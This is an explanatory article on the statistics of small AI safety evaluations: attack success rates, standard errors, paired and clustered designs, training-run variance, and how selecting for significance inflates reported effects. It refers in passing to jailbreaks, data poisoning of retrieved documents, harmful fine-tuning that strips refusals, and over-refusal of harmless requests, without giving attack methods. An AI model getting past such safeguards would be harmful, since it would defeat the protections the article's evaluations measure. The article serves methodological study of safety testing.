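# Selection bias and overstated effects in small evaluations of AI safety interventions

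## What a safety evaluation estimates and how it can overstate

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes help with things that their developers want them to refuse, such as writing a phishing email. To make this rarer, developers and academic researchers train the model to refuse, filter the requests it receives, or add a system prompt, a standing instruction given to the model before every conversation. Each of these is a safety intervention, a change to a model or its surroundings meant to reduce harmful behaviour. To test an intervention, researchers attack the model with and without it and count how often the attacks succeed. Attacking a model to find its faults is called red-teaming, and an attack that gets past a model's safety training is called a jailbreak.

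These tests are often small. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the usual test sets hold between 100 and 500 harmful prompts, and that some papers use only 40 or 50. Small tests give noisy results, but noise alone doesn't bias them, since it makes an intervention look worse about as often as it makes it look better. Selection bias arises when people keep, report or publish results because of how they turned out, which makes the errors in those results lean in one direction. It is hard to say how much this inflates the reported gains of safety interventions, or whether it does so systematically, without first being clear about what such a test estimates.

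### One study from start to finish

Suppose a team tests whether a new system prompt makes a model safer (the numbers here are invented). The team sends each of 200 harmful prompts to the model once without the system prompt and once with it, which produces 400 responses. A judge then labels each response as harmful or not. The judge can be a person, a simple rule such as a search for the words "I can't help", or another language model with grading instructions. The judge labels 40 responses as harmful without the system prompt and 24 with it. The attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that produce the unwanted behaviour according to the judge, falls from 20% to 12%, a difference of 8 percentage points.

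The subtraction is correct for these 200 prompts, but the team cares about harmful requests in general, and a different 200 would have given different counts. Even the same prompts might give different counts on a second run, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats an evaluation's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population, and separates the variation due to which questions were drawn from the variation in the model's answers to each question.

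A study's estimand is the true quantity it is meant to estimate. In the example, the estimand is the fall in the success rate over the whole population of harmful requests, and the observed fall of 8 points is an estimate of it. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and its expected value over repetitions of the same study. Here it is about 3.6 points, if we treat the two sets of responses as separate samples. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors to either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 1 point to about 15. Over many repetitions, about 95 in 100 intervals built this way would contain the expected value.

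The result is also statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the system prompt had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would appear in only about 3% of repetitions. This is evidence that the prompt has some effect, but poor evidence of how large the effect is, as the wide interval shows.

Power is the probability that a study finds a significant effect when an effect of a stated size exists. If the system prompt lowers the true rate from 20% to 16%, the team's study has a power of about 18%, so about four out of five teams running it would find nothing significant. If the true fall is 8 points, the power is still only about 59%. In an example from Miller with no randomness in the answers, an evaluation needs nearly 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two models.

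### What the number is an estimate of

The vagueness of "harmful requests in general" matters. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem with an imaginary medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on standard care. That result is a descriptive claim about the people in the trial. Saying that other patients would survive at the same rates is an inferential claim. Calling the new treatment superior is an evaluative claim, which also depends on whether three-year survival is the right measure and on what the side effects are.

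The team with the system prompt faces the same three steps. It observed fewer harmful responses, infers that the system prompt reduces them elsewhere, and would like to conclude that the model is safer and otherwise no worse. The most common side effect of safety interventions is over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests. A system prompt that made the model refuse everything would bring the attack success rate to zero, but the model would be useless. Beyer and colleagues complain that few papers on defences account for this trade-off comprehensively.

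An attack success rate estimates what Chouldechova and colleagues call the attack success probability. To define that probability, a researcher has to specify a criterion of success (what a perfectly informed judge would count as harmful), a distribution of goals (which harmful requests come up, and how often) and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and can do. The researcher also has to decide how to combine several attempts at one request into a single verdict. Two studies can both report an attack success rate but differ in any of these choices.

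They then give two requirements that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison of rates. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the estimands themselves must be worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another fails this requirement however many patients take part, and so does comparing a success rate from single attempts with one that counts the best of several hundred. The second is measurement validity, which means that each observed rate must measure its estimand. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction for AI benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST. They estimate accuracy on the benchmark's own questions separately from "generalized" accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

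An effect can be overstated only relative to a particular estimand. The 8-point effect may be about right for blunt requests in English but far too large for attackers who reword a request until it works.

### Points, halvings and shares

The same counts can also make an effect look large or small, depending on whether the change is reported in relative or absolute terms. An intervention that lowers the attack success rate from 4% to 2% and one that lowers it from 60% to 30% both halve the rate, but the first lowers it by 2 percentage points and the second by 30.

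| Measure | 4% to 2% | 60% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute fall | 2 points | 30 points |
| Relative fall in harmful responses | 50% | 50% |
| Relative rise in safe responses | 2% (from 96% to 98%) | 75% (from 40% to 70%) |

All of these figures are correct. The first intervention prevents one harmful response in every 50 attacks, which sounds modest, but it also removes half of the harm that remained. Which description matters depends on how the model is used. If a model receives millions of attacks, halving an already low rate of harmful responses may be a large benefit.

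A relative measure on its own, though, does not show the baseline rate or how much evidence there is. In a study with 200 prompts per condition, a fall from 4% to 2% is a fall from eight harmful responses to four, and the data would be compatible with anything from a fall of about 85% to a rise of about 60%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research lab, calculates that a study needs about 4,670 prompts per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving from 1%. Reports should therefore give both rates and the counts behind them. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025), a study of how defences against one risk affect others, summarises one of its experiments using relative changes but gives the absolute scores in an appendix, so readers can recover the baseline, which is impossible when a paper gives only the percentage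 reduction.

### Noise, selection and the wrong measurement

An estimate can exceed the true value because of random noise, selection acting on that noise, or a test that measures the wrong thing. These three causes can look identical in a results table, but a larger sample affects them very differently.

Noise is the simplest source of error. In an example from Beyer and colleagues, 75 of 150 attacks succeed, and the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 42% to 58%. Using four times as many prompts halves the standard error, and with enough prompts the estimate settles on its expected value.

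Picking the best of several results overstates the effect only when the estimates are noisy. Suppose the team tests five wordings of its system prompt against the same baseline, each on 200 fresh prompts, and every wording truly lowers the rate from 20% to 16%. Each estimate is right on average, but the best of the five will show an average fall of about 7 points rather than the true 4, because the winner is usually the wording that had the luckiest prompts. With 2,000 prompts per wording, the best would show a fall of about 5 points. A larger sample reduces the overstatement but doesn't eliminate it, and a team loses some of that improvement if it responds to easier testing by trying more wordings.

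Readers can also introduce selection bias. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven models, with 250 observations for each, and reports that 14 of the 21 possible pairs differ significantly, without correcting for the number of comparisons. If all seven models were equally safe, about one pair would be expected to differ significantly by chance. Chance is a poor explanation for 14 significant pairs, but it could still explain any one pair that a reader picks out because it looks interesting.

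When a test measures the wrong thing, more data makes the result more precise without correcting it. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which attacks succeed exactly 50% of the time against each of two models, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. The judge errs more often towards "harmful" for one model and towards "harmless" for the other, so the expected measured success rates are 60% and 46%. If the second model were the first one plus an intervention, the test would be expected to show a 14-point fall in attack success even though the true rate had not changed.

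Beyer and colleagues reanalysed a published comparison of OpenAI's model o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts. Using an automated judge's scores, which they had to read off a figure, they found that o1 refused significantly more often (p ≈ 0.004, the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally safe). Using human judgements, they found that the models refused 92% and 90% of the time, which was not a significant difference (p ≈ 0.38). The automated judge had scored both models too low, Claude more so than o1. Beyer and colleagues add that the original paper's wider conclusions still stand because larger internal tests support them.

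The prompts can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large jailbreak study, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that only one would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy if the model complied.

Unlike selection, invalid measurement can either overstate or understate an effect. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) tests TrustRAG, a defence for models that answer from retrieved documents, some of which an attacker has poisoned. It scores the same saved answers in two ways. A rule that searches for the attacker's target text shows no net benefit, since the defence prevents 20 successful attacks but introduces 20 others. A language model that judges whether each answer endorses the attacker's false claim finds 35 successful attacks without the defence and 11 with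 it. The rule, which also counts answers that mention the false claim in order to reject it, understated the benefit.

Even an accurate success rate can miss the harm of interest. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) reports an experiment on AI agents that use software tools, in which a defence called spotlighting lowers the attack success rate from 48% to 40%, while the number of episodes in the two most severe categories rises from one to three. These counts are far too small to show that spotlighting makes severe attacks more likely, but they do show that a success rate alone doesn't measure severity.

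Kaur gives three conditions for an evaluation: enough data, prompts that represent real use, and results that carry over to attacks outside the test set. More prompts of the same kind help only with the first. A researcher who tries several judges and keeps the one that makes the intervention look best may be selecting a systematic error rather than a chance result. In that case, no number of additional prompts will remove the overstatement.

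### What "small" can refer to

A study can be large by one measure and small by another. The number of prompts gets the most attention, and there are decent reasons for keeping it low. Beyer and colleagues point out that GCG, a widely used automated attack, needs about 256,000 runs of the model per prompt at its default settings. They also grant that a small set is enough when the effect is large enough. A fall from 90% to 10% on 50 prompts, for example, leaves little doubt about the direction of the effect. Small sets are least informative about modest differences and rare failures. *Membrane* (2026) tests filters for harmful requests on 320 harmful prompts, and even if a filter lets none of them through, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is 1.2%.

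Drawing more responses per prompt reduces the error from randomness in the model's answers, but not the error from the choice of prompts. Reports can confuse the number of responses with the number of prompts. Kaur discusses the published documentation for Anthropic's model Claude 2, which counts four flagged prompts out of 328, or about 1.2%, although the test drew five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The rate per response, which is closer to what users experience, cannot be calculated from the published figures.

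If the intervention involves training, the number of training runs also matters, because a second run with a different random starting point produces a somewhat different model. *The Great Pretender* (2026) cites work by Fraser and colleagues, who found that chance and trivial changes of procedure caused surprising variation in the safety scores of fine-tuned models (models that have had further training). They concluded that researchers need several runs despite the cost. Testing one trained model on ten thousand prompts measures that model precisely but still provides only one sample of the training method's results.

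The same goes for attacks and models. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) reports results for a defence called RA-LLM on a single model, Vicuna-7b. Across ten of the attacks in its tables, the success rate ranges from 2% to 52%. A paper that happened to test only the attack with the 2% success rate could report a near-perfect defence with a narrow confidence interval.

In human red-teaming, the number of messages can greatly overstate the sample size. If an expert sends a hundred messages, each informed by the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial. An exercise in which five people each conduct one long campaign therefore has a sample size of five, even if they send thousands of messages.

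## How much noise a small evaluation contains

Prompts, sampled responses and training runs each add random error to a measured effect. An invented example, which later sections also use, allows these errors to be compared on the same scale. In the example, the true attack success rate against a model is 30% without a safety intervention and 25% with it, so the true effect is a drop of 5 percentage points. A team tests each arm of the study (the model with and without the intervention) on 100 prompts, sampling one response per prompt.

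### One rate and the difference between two

If the prompts are independent draws, the standard error of a single success rate is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true rate and n is the number of prompts. Each prompt behaves like a toss of a biased coin, which has a variance of p(1 − p), and averaging over n tosses divides that variance by n. Researchers don't know p, so they put the observed rate in its place. In the example, the standard error is 4.6 points for the arm at 30% and 4.3 points for the arm at 25%.

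When the two arms use separate prompts, their errors are independent and their variances add up:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

This gives about 6.3 points, which is larger than the effect the team is looking for. About one team in five would observe a higher success rate with the intervention than without it. Another one in five would observe a fall of more than 10 points, twice the true effect. These errors cancel out across all the studies, but a reader who sees only the most impressive ones will overestimate the effect.

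### The same prompts in both arms

The team can do much better by sending the same 100 prompts to both arms. Suppose that 22 attacks succeed in both arms and 67 fail in both. Another 8 succeed only without the intervention, so those prompts improve, and 3 succeed only with it, so those worsen. The rates are still 30% and 25%, but the 89 prompts with the same outcome in both arms contribute nothing to the difference. If b is the share of prompts that improve and c the share that worsen, the standard error is

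SE of the paired difference = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

With b = 0.08 and c = 0.03, this is about 3.3 points, roughly half the earlier figure. The reduction comes from the correlation between the arms. Some requests are easier to refuse than others in both arms, and the subtraction removes this shared difficulty. Miller calls the reduction "free" and recommends the paired calculation wherever it is practicable. The calculation requires the result for every prompt, so a reader who has only the two rates can't recover b and c and has to use the 6.3 points.

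The usual jailbreak test sets include JBB-Behaviors with 100 harmful prompts, StrongREJECT with 313 and AdvBench with 520, according to Beyer and colleagues. Some papers use subsets of 40 prompts. The following standard errors, in percentage points, are for tests of these four sizes with the success rates of the running example.

| Prompts per arm | One rate of 30% | Difference, separate prompts | Difference, same prompts |
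|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (smallest subset) | 7.2 | 10.0 | 5.2 |
| 100 (JBB-Behaviors) | 4.6 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| 313 (StrongREJECT) | 2.6 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 520 (AdvBench) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

An unpaired effect of 5 percentage points is less than two standard errors from zero even when measured on all of AdvBench. Beyer and colleagues give an example of 75 successes in 150 attacks, with an interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. They consider even that interval too optimistic about real use, because the calculation treats the model as deterministic and real users' prompts won't come from the same simple distribution as the test set.

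### Prompts that resemble one another

All of these formulas assume that the prompts are independent, but test sets often contain groups of near-duplicates. HarmfulQA has 1,920 prompts, but Beyer and colleagues describe it as highly repetitive. For example, 20 of the prompts ask how to use cultural studies for various harmful purposes. A model that refuses the first few of these will probably refuse most of the others, so the later prompts add little information.

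Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in each group, and ρ (the intraclass correlation) is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between groups. If the team's 100 prompts were ten requests, each worded ten ways, and ρ were 0.3, the design effect would be 3.7. The unpaired standard error would rise from 6.3 to about 12 points, and the 100 prompts would provide about as much information as 27 independent ones.

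Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how the number of templates affects noise in scores on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With 100 problems from only ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% confidence interval was about 13 to 14 points wide in both cases, so it contained the model's true score 99% of the time with 100 templates and 51% of the time with ten.

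Grouping can also add very little noise. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories, Qiu found that differences between repositories typically accounted for only about 3% of the variation. Drawing 40 tasks from just two repositories raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Both sets test capability, so neither measures ρ for harmful requests. Still, ten wordings of one request seem more like ten variants of a mathematics problem than ten tasks from one repository.

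Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which takes the ordinary variance and adds a term for every pair of prompts in the same group:

clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different prompts from one group, s̄ is the average score over all prompts, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If scores within a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller found clustered standard errors 1.1 to 3 times as large as the ordinary ones on three real test sets.

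In a paired study, the same formula applies to the differences between arms. Taking differences cancels out any difficulty a request has in both arms, but the differences still cluster by kind of request if the intervention blocks some kinds and not others.

The correction needs a fair number of groups. Qiu tried a related method, which resamples whole groups, and its 95% intervals covered the right answer only 85% of the time with ten templates. When all 40 programming tasks came from a single repository, the intervals never covered the right answer, because one repository contains no information about how repositories differ. Widening the ordinary interval with a value of ρ estimated from other data worked much better, covering the right answer between 93% and 98% of the time for single-attempt scores. A safety team with ten groups of prompts could likewise take ρ from an earlier evaluation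 if its prompts formed similar groups.

### Several responses to one prompt

A model can refuse a request once and comply with it the next time. How often this happens depends partly on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models flipped between refusing and complying at a mean rate of 7.8% at temperature 0, where word choice should hardly vary, and 19.4% at temperature 1.

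With one response per prompt, the standard errors of 6.3 and 3.3 points already include this variation. Some of the 11 prompts that changed between the arms would have changed if the team had simply run the same arm twice. Drawing more responses averages this part out. Miller writes the variance of a score as

variance = (V₁ + V₂ / K) / n

where V₁ is the variation between prompts in their true success rates, V₂ is the average variation between responses to the same prompt, and K is the number of responses per prompt. If the two parts contributed equally to the paired comparison in the running example, ten responses per prompt would lower its standard error from 3.3 to 2.4 points. No number of responses would bring it below 2.3, because V₁ shrinks only with more prompts.

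A researcher who treats ten responses to each of 100 prompts as 1,000 independent tests would calculate a standard error of 1.4 percentage points for the 30% arm. The correct figure could be as high as 4.6 points if the model answers each prompt the same way every time.

Setting the temperature to zero is a simple way to remove sampling noise, but it changes the quantity being estimated, because most users interact with a model that samples its words. According to Beyer and colleagues, most jailbreak studies use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next word. Models that look safe under greedy decoding can still produce harmful responses a significant fraction of the time when sampled.

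Lowering the sampling temperature may not even reduce the noise. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always answers correctly where that chance was above one half and always answers incorrectly where it was below, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4.

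### One training run per arm

A system prompt or a filter doesn't change the model's weights, so the errors above are the main ones. Safety training adds another source of error because its result depends on the random seed, the number that sets such things as the order of the training examples. All the prompts in an arm go to the same trained model, so luck in its training affects the whole arm.

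Suppose that the success rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, and that the team trains one model for each arm. The variances add up as before, so the training runs alone contribute √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. The total standard error is

SE = √(σ²/R₁ + σ²/R₂ + SEₚ²)

where σ is the standard deviation between runs, R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of runs in the two arms, and SEₚ is the error from prompts and responses. With the same prompts in both arms, the running example comes out as follows.

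| Prompts per arm | No variation between runs | One run per arm | Five runs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 5.7 | 2.6 |

Testing on 10,000 prompts with one run per arm gives a less precise estimate of the training method's effect than testing on 100 prompts with five runs per arm. With only one run per arm, an interval based on the prompts alone would extend less than a point to either side of the estimate, although the real uncertainty is about 11 points.

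Whether this variation counts as error depends on what the evaluation is meant to estimate. A developer can ignore it when checking whether the particular model it is about to release is safer than the last one, but it does count as error in a paper that recommends a training method to other people. If the baseline is a fixed, published model and only the intervention involves training, only one arm varies, and the floor is 4 points rather than 5.7.

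Few measurements of σ exist for safety training, and those rest on very few runs. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained the model Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests, using three recipes with two seeds each. Across the training stages it compared, the rate of unsafe answers to harmful prompts differed by at most 2.3 points between seeds. Over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, differed by up to 8 points.

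*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) tests defences against harmful fine-tuning, in which an attacker removes a model's refusals by training it further. Two runs of an identical configuration differed by 8 points in harm score before the attack and by 20 points in refusal rate after it, though the 20 points amount to only two responses out of ten. The study sampled responses without a fixed seed, so these gaps reflect random sampling and the tiny test set as well as variation in training. The paper describes the spread as about as large as several of the differences it reports between methods.

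Another measurement comes from ordinary fine-tuning rather than safety training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser and colleagues trained models on harmless data and measured how harmful they became. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Fine-tuning still made the model substantially more harmful in every case.

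The running example's standard deviation of 4 points is plausible but probably on the high side for a recipe like those in *Safety for Whom?*, since two runs with that standard deviation would differ by 4.5 points on average. Pairs of runs don't support a much more precise conclusion, because when a standard deviation is estimated from only two runs, the 95% interval for the true value extends from less than half the estimate to about 30 times the estimate.

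Fixing the seed only makes a study report the same lucky or unlucky draw each time, and it may not even do that. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites work in which image classifiers and small or fine-tuned language models diverged with every seed fixed, because of tiny differences in how the hardware did the calculations or one small disturbance early in training.

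### Intervals when the counts are small

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. The approximation is good for 75 successes in 150 but poor when there are few prompts or when the rate is close to 0% or 100%. A successful safety intervention pushes the rate towards 0%.

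An interval based on the standard error fails most clearly when no attack succeeds. If a defence blocks all of 50 attacks, the observed success rate and the calculated standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if 50 prompts had proved the defence perfect. With 100 prompts and one, two or three successes, the interval extends below zero.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with true success rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal interval contained it 92.5% of the time. This modest shortfall is an average over all rates. If the true rate is 2%, the interval from 100 prompts contains it only about 87% of the time, almost entirely because about one test in eight produces no successes.

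For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend replacing the normal interval with either of two alternatives, one of which is the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval includes every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from that possible true rate instead of the observed one. For 0 successes in 50, it runs from 0% to 7.1%. For 2 in 100, it runs from 0.6% to 7.0%, while the normal interval runs from −0.7% to 4.7%.

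The other option is a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating all true rates as equally likely, updates on the s successes in n prompts to get a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution, and takes the middle 95% of it. This gives nearly the same interval as the first option. Beyer and colleagues use a third method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, which contains the true rate at least 95% of the time but is usually wider than necessary.

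Researchers agree less about paired comparisons. Bowyer and colleagues favour a Bayesian model of the correlation between the arms. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations for samples of 15 to 100 and preferred an interval by Bonett and Price, which adds one imaginary prompt to the improvements and one to the deteriorations before applying the paired formula. This interval had better coverage in the worst cases and fewer false positives. The simulations deliberately included lopsided cases, in which one arm wins nearly all the disagreements. A filter that blocks some attacks and almost never lets in a new one produces this pattern, which is a reason to give these results weight in safety work.

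For the running example's 8 improvements and 3 deteriorations, the Bonett-Price interval runs from about −2 to 12 points, almost the same as the normal interval. For a significance test on paired yes-or-no outcomes, Arawjo recommends the McNemar mid-p test, which uses only the 11 prompts that changed. Its p-value is the probability that tosses of a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly as 8 to 3, counting the observed split at half weight. In this example, p ≈ 0.15.

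Many researchers use the bootstrap instead, which redraws samples from the observed results and records how much the estimate moves. It doesn't make up for a small sample. If a test had no successes, every redrawn sample will also have none, so the estimate doesn't move. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow for small samples. Arawjo found that on paired yes-or-no data, none of the bootstrap methods reached 95% coverage even at 100 prompts, and advises strongly against using them with fewer.

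Miller recommends the normal approximation, mainly with large evaluations in mind. Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works for thousands of questions, but do not name a sample size at which it becomes safe. At 100 prompts and a rate near 30%, the choice of interval matters much less than whether the researcher has accounted for similarity between prompts and variation between training runs. None of these methods can detect from prompt counts alone that both arms came from a single training run.

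### The comparison of o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In their reanalysis of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Beyer and colleagues also checked a claim about over-refusal. In 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that reasoning models such as o1 gave fewer harmful answers than existing models and also refused fewer harmless requests. The public evidence was the 313 harmful prompts in StrongREJECT and 250 harmless ones in XSTest. Beyer and colleagues estimated the counts by measuring pixels in the OpenAI paper's figure.

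| | o1 correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet correct | Difference | Standard error | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (313 prompts) | 274 (87.5%) | 247 (78.9%) | 8.6 points | 3.0 points | 0.004 |
| XSTest (250 prompts) | 232 (92.8%) | 222 (88.8%) | 4.0 points | 2.6 points | 0.12 |

The difference on harmful prompts is significant, though that result depends on the automated judge, as the human labels described earlier showed. The difference on harmless prompts is not significant. The claim needs both differences, and Beyer and colleagues conclude that these two test sets alone can't support it. o1 may still refuse harmless requests considerably less often, because the 95% interval for the XSTest difference runs from about −1 to 9 points.

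The reanalysis also uses a formula meant for models tested on separate prompts, although both models answered the same ones, and this could have changed whether the difference was significant. If o1 and Claude had disagreed on 24 or fewer of the 250 prompts, for example 17 in o1's favour and 7 in Claude's, the McNemar mid-p test would have found a significant difference from the same totals. With 42 disagreements, about what unrelated errors would produce, the p-value would have stayed near 0.12. The figure contains only the totals, so it doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

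Beyer and colleagues accept the original finding because of larger internal datasets. Those datasets are not public, so outside researchers have only the 250 and 313 prompts.

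## Why significant results from small studies are too large

When readers see only statistically significant results, random errors no longer cancel out, because luck helps determine which results are significant. A team whose prompts happened to favour the intervention is more likely to get a significant result. The significant estimates are therefore too large on average, even if every team measured and calculated correctly. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the value of the prize.

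### From a threshold to an overestimate

In the running example, the true attack success rate falls from 30% to 25%, and with 100 separate prompts per arm the standard error of the difference is 6.3 points. A difference is significant at the 5% level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, so the observed fall must exceed 12.4 points. The true fall is 5 points, so an accurate estimate can't be significant, and even the smallest significant fall is about two and a half times the true one.

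The average significant fall is larger still, and a short derivation gives its size. Let D be the true effect, s the standard error and d the fall that a team observes. Over many repetitions, d approximately follows a normal distribution with mean D and standard deviation s. The quantity Z = (d − D)/s, which measures how lucky the team was, then follows the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The observed fall is significant when Z is greater than

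a = 1.96 − D/s

In the example, D/s is 0.79 and a is 1.17, so a team gets a significant result only if its estimate is at least 1.17 standard errors above average. The probability of this is 1 − Φ(a), or about 12%, where Φ(a) is the share of the standard normal distribution below a.

The significant falls make up the part of the bell curve to the right of a, which is a truncated normal distribution. To find its mean, we integrate zφ(z) from a upwards, where φ is the height of the curve, and divide by the share of the curve in that part. The slope of φ at any point z is −zφ(z), so the integral is simply φ(a). This gives

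mean of Z above a = φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a))

average significant fall = D + s × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a))

With φ(a) = 0.202 and 1 − Φ(a) = 0.122, the fraction φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a)) is 1.66. Luck adds 1.66 × 6.3, or about 10.5 points, to the true fall of 5 points, so the average significant fall is about 15.5 points.

If a thousand teams ran this study, about 122 would find a significant fall, 3 would find a significant rise, and the other 875 would find nothing significant, with an average fall of 3.6 points. The average fall across all thousand studies would be 5 points, but a reader who saw only the 122 significant falls could not work that out from their average.

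### Errors of size and errors of sign

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, proposed that researchers calculate what would happen if they repeated a study with the same design and a plausible true effect. Besides power, they define two quantities. The exaggeration ratio, or expected Type M (magnitude) error, is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The Type S (sign) error rate is the probability that a significant estimate points in the wrong direction. For a normally distributed estimate of a positive effect, it is

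sign error rate = Φ(−1.96 − D/s) / power

In the running example, this is 0.003 divided by 0.125, or about 2%. The next table shows how the results change with the number of prompts when the true fall is still 5 points and the two arms use separate prompts.

| Prompts per arm | Smallest significant fall | Power | Average size of significant estimates | Exaggeration ratio | Sign error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
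| 40 | 19.5 points | 8% | 24 points | 4.8 | 9% |
| 100 | 12.4 points | 12% | 15 points | 3.1 | 2% |
| 313 | 7.0 points | 29% | 9 points | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| 520 | 5.4 points | 44% | 7.5 points | 1.5 | below 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 71% | 6 points | 1.2 | below 0.1% |

Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration starts to be a problem when power falls below 50%, and sign errors only when it falls below 10%. At 80% power, the usual target in medical trials, the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12. The running example would need about 1,250 prompts per arm to reach 80% power.

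Whether a sample is small depends on the size of the effect being studied. In one of their cases, a survey of 2,972 people, 56% of the most attractive parents had a girl as their first child, against 48% of the others, a significant difference of 8 points. Other research on sex ratios suggested a true difference well below 1 point. Even if the true difference were a full point, significant results from this design would be about eight times too large on average, and 19% would have the wrong sign. Another study reported a 17-point difference in voting preference between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle. If the true difference were 2 points, which they consider the upper end of what is plausible, the study would have 6% power, and significant results would average 9.7 times the true difference.

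In the running example, sending the same 100 prompts to both arms lowers the standard error to 3.3 points, raises power to 33% and reduces the exaggeration ratio to 1.7. These figures assume that the intervention involves no training. Suppose instead that the team trains one model per arm and that results vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, as in the earlier calculation. If the team ignores this variation, it will still treat any difference above 6.4 points as significant, although the standard error is now 6.5 points. It will report a significant result about 45% of the time, but those results will be 2.2 times too large on average, and about 9% will have the wrong sign.

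The exaggeration ratio describes one intervention with a known effect, while readers see results from many interventions, some of which have no effect. Suppose researchers test 100 interventions on 100 prompts per arm, and 20 of them lower the success rate by 5 points while the other 80 do nothing. On average, 2.4 of the useful interventions and 2 of the useless ones will show a significant fall. These significant falls will again average about 15 points, but the true effects of the interventions that produced them will average less than 3 points.

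All of these calculations need the true effect, which is unknown. A researcher can't use the study's own estimate instead. If a team in the running example observed a fall of 15 points and assumed that this was the true effect, it would calculate a power of 66% when the real power is 12%. Tanboga (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial*, entirely rejects calculating power from the observed effect, because the result only restates the p-value. A p-value of exactly 0.05 gives an "observed power" of 50%, whatever the sample size. Gelman and Carlin take the effect from earlier research and recommend trying a range of values, though they concede that published effects may also be too large. Research on safety interventions is young, so the range will often be wide.

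Some statisticians doubt that the two error rates are worth calculating. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, an article in a psychology methods journal, argues that they help little with designing studies or interpreting results, though it grants that they are useful for teaching and for discussing studies with poor research practices. It favours reporting an estimate adjusted for selection, or the critical effect size, which is the smallest estimate that would have been significant. The critical effect size in the running example is 12.4 points, and calculating it requires no guess about the true effect. A reader who thinks that system prompts rarely achieve more than 10 points can see that the study could only produce significant results by overestimating. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, says that he wouldn't typically use these tools himself because he doesn't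 want to summarise results by their significance. Neither source disputes that estimates selected for significance are too large.

### Authors, reviewers and laboratories as filters

The derivation doesn't depend on who applies the threshold. An author may decide that a non-significant result isn't worth writing up, a reviewer may reject the paper, or a laboratory may leave the result out of its announcement. Each decision can be reasonable on its own; for example, a laboratory would lose readers if it announced every prompt that failed to help.

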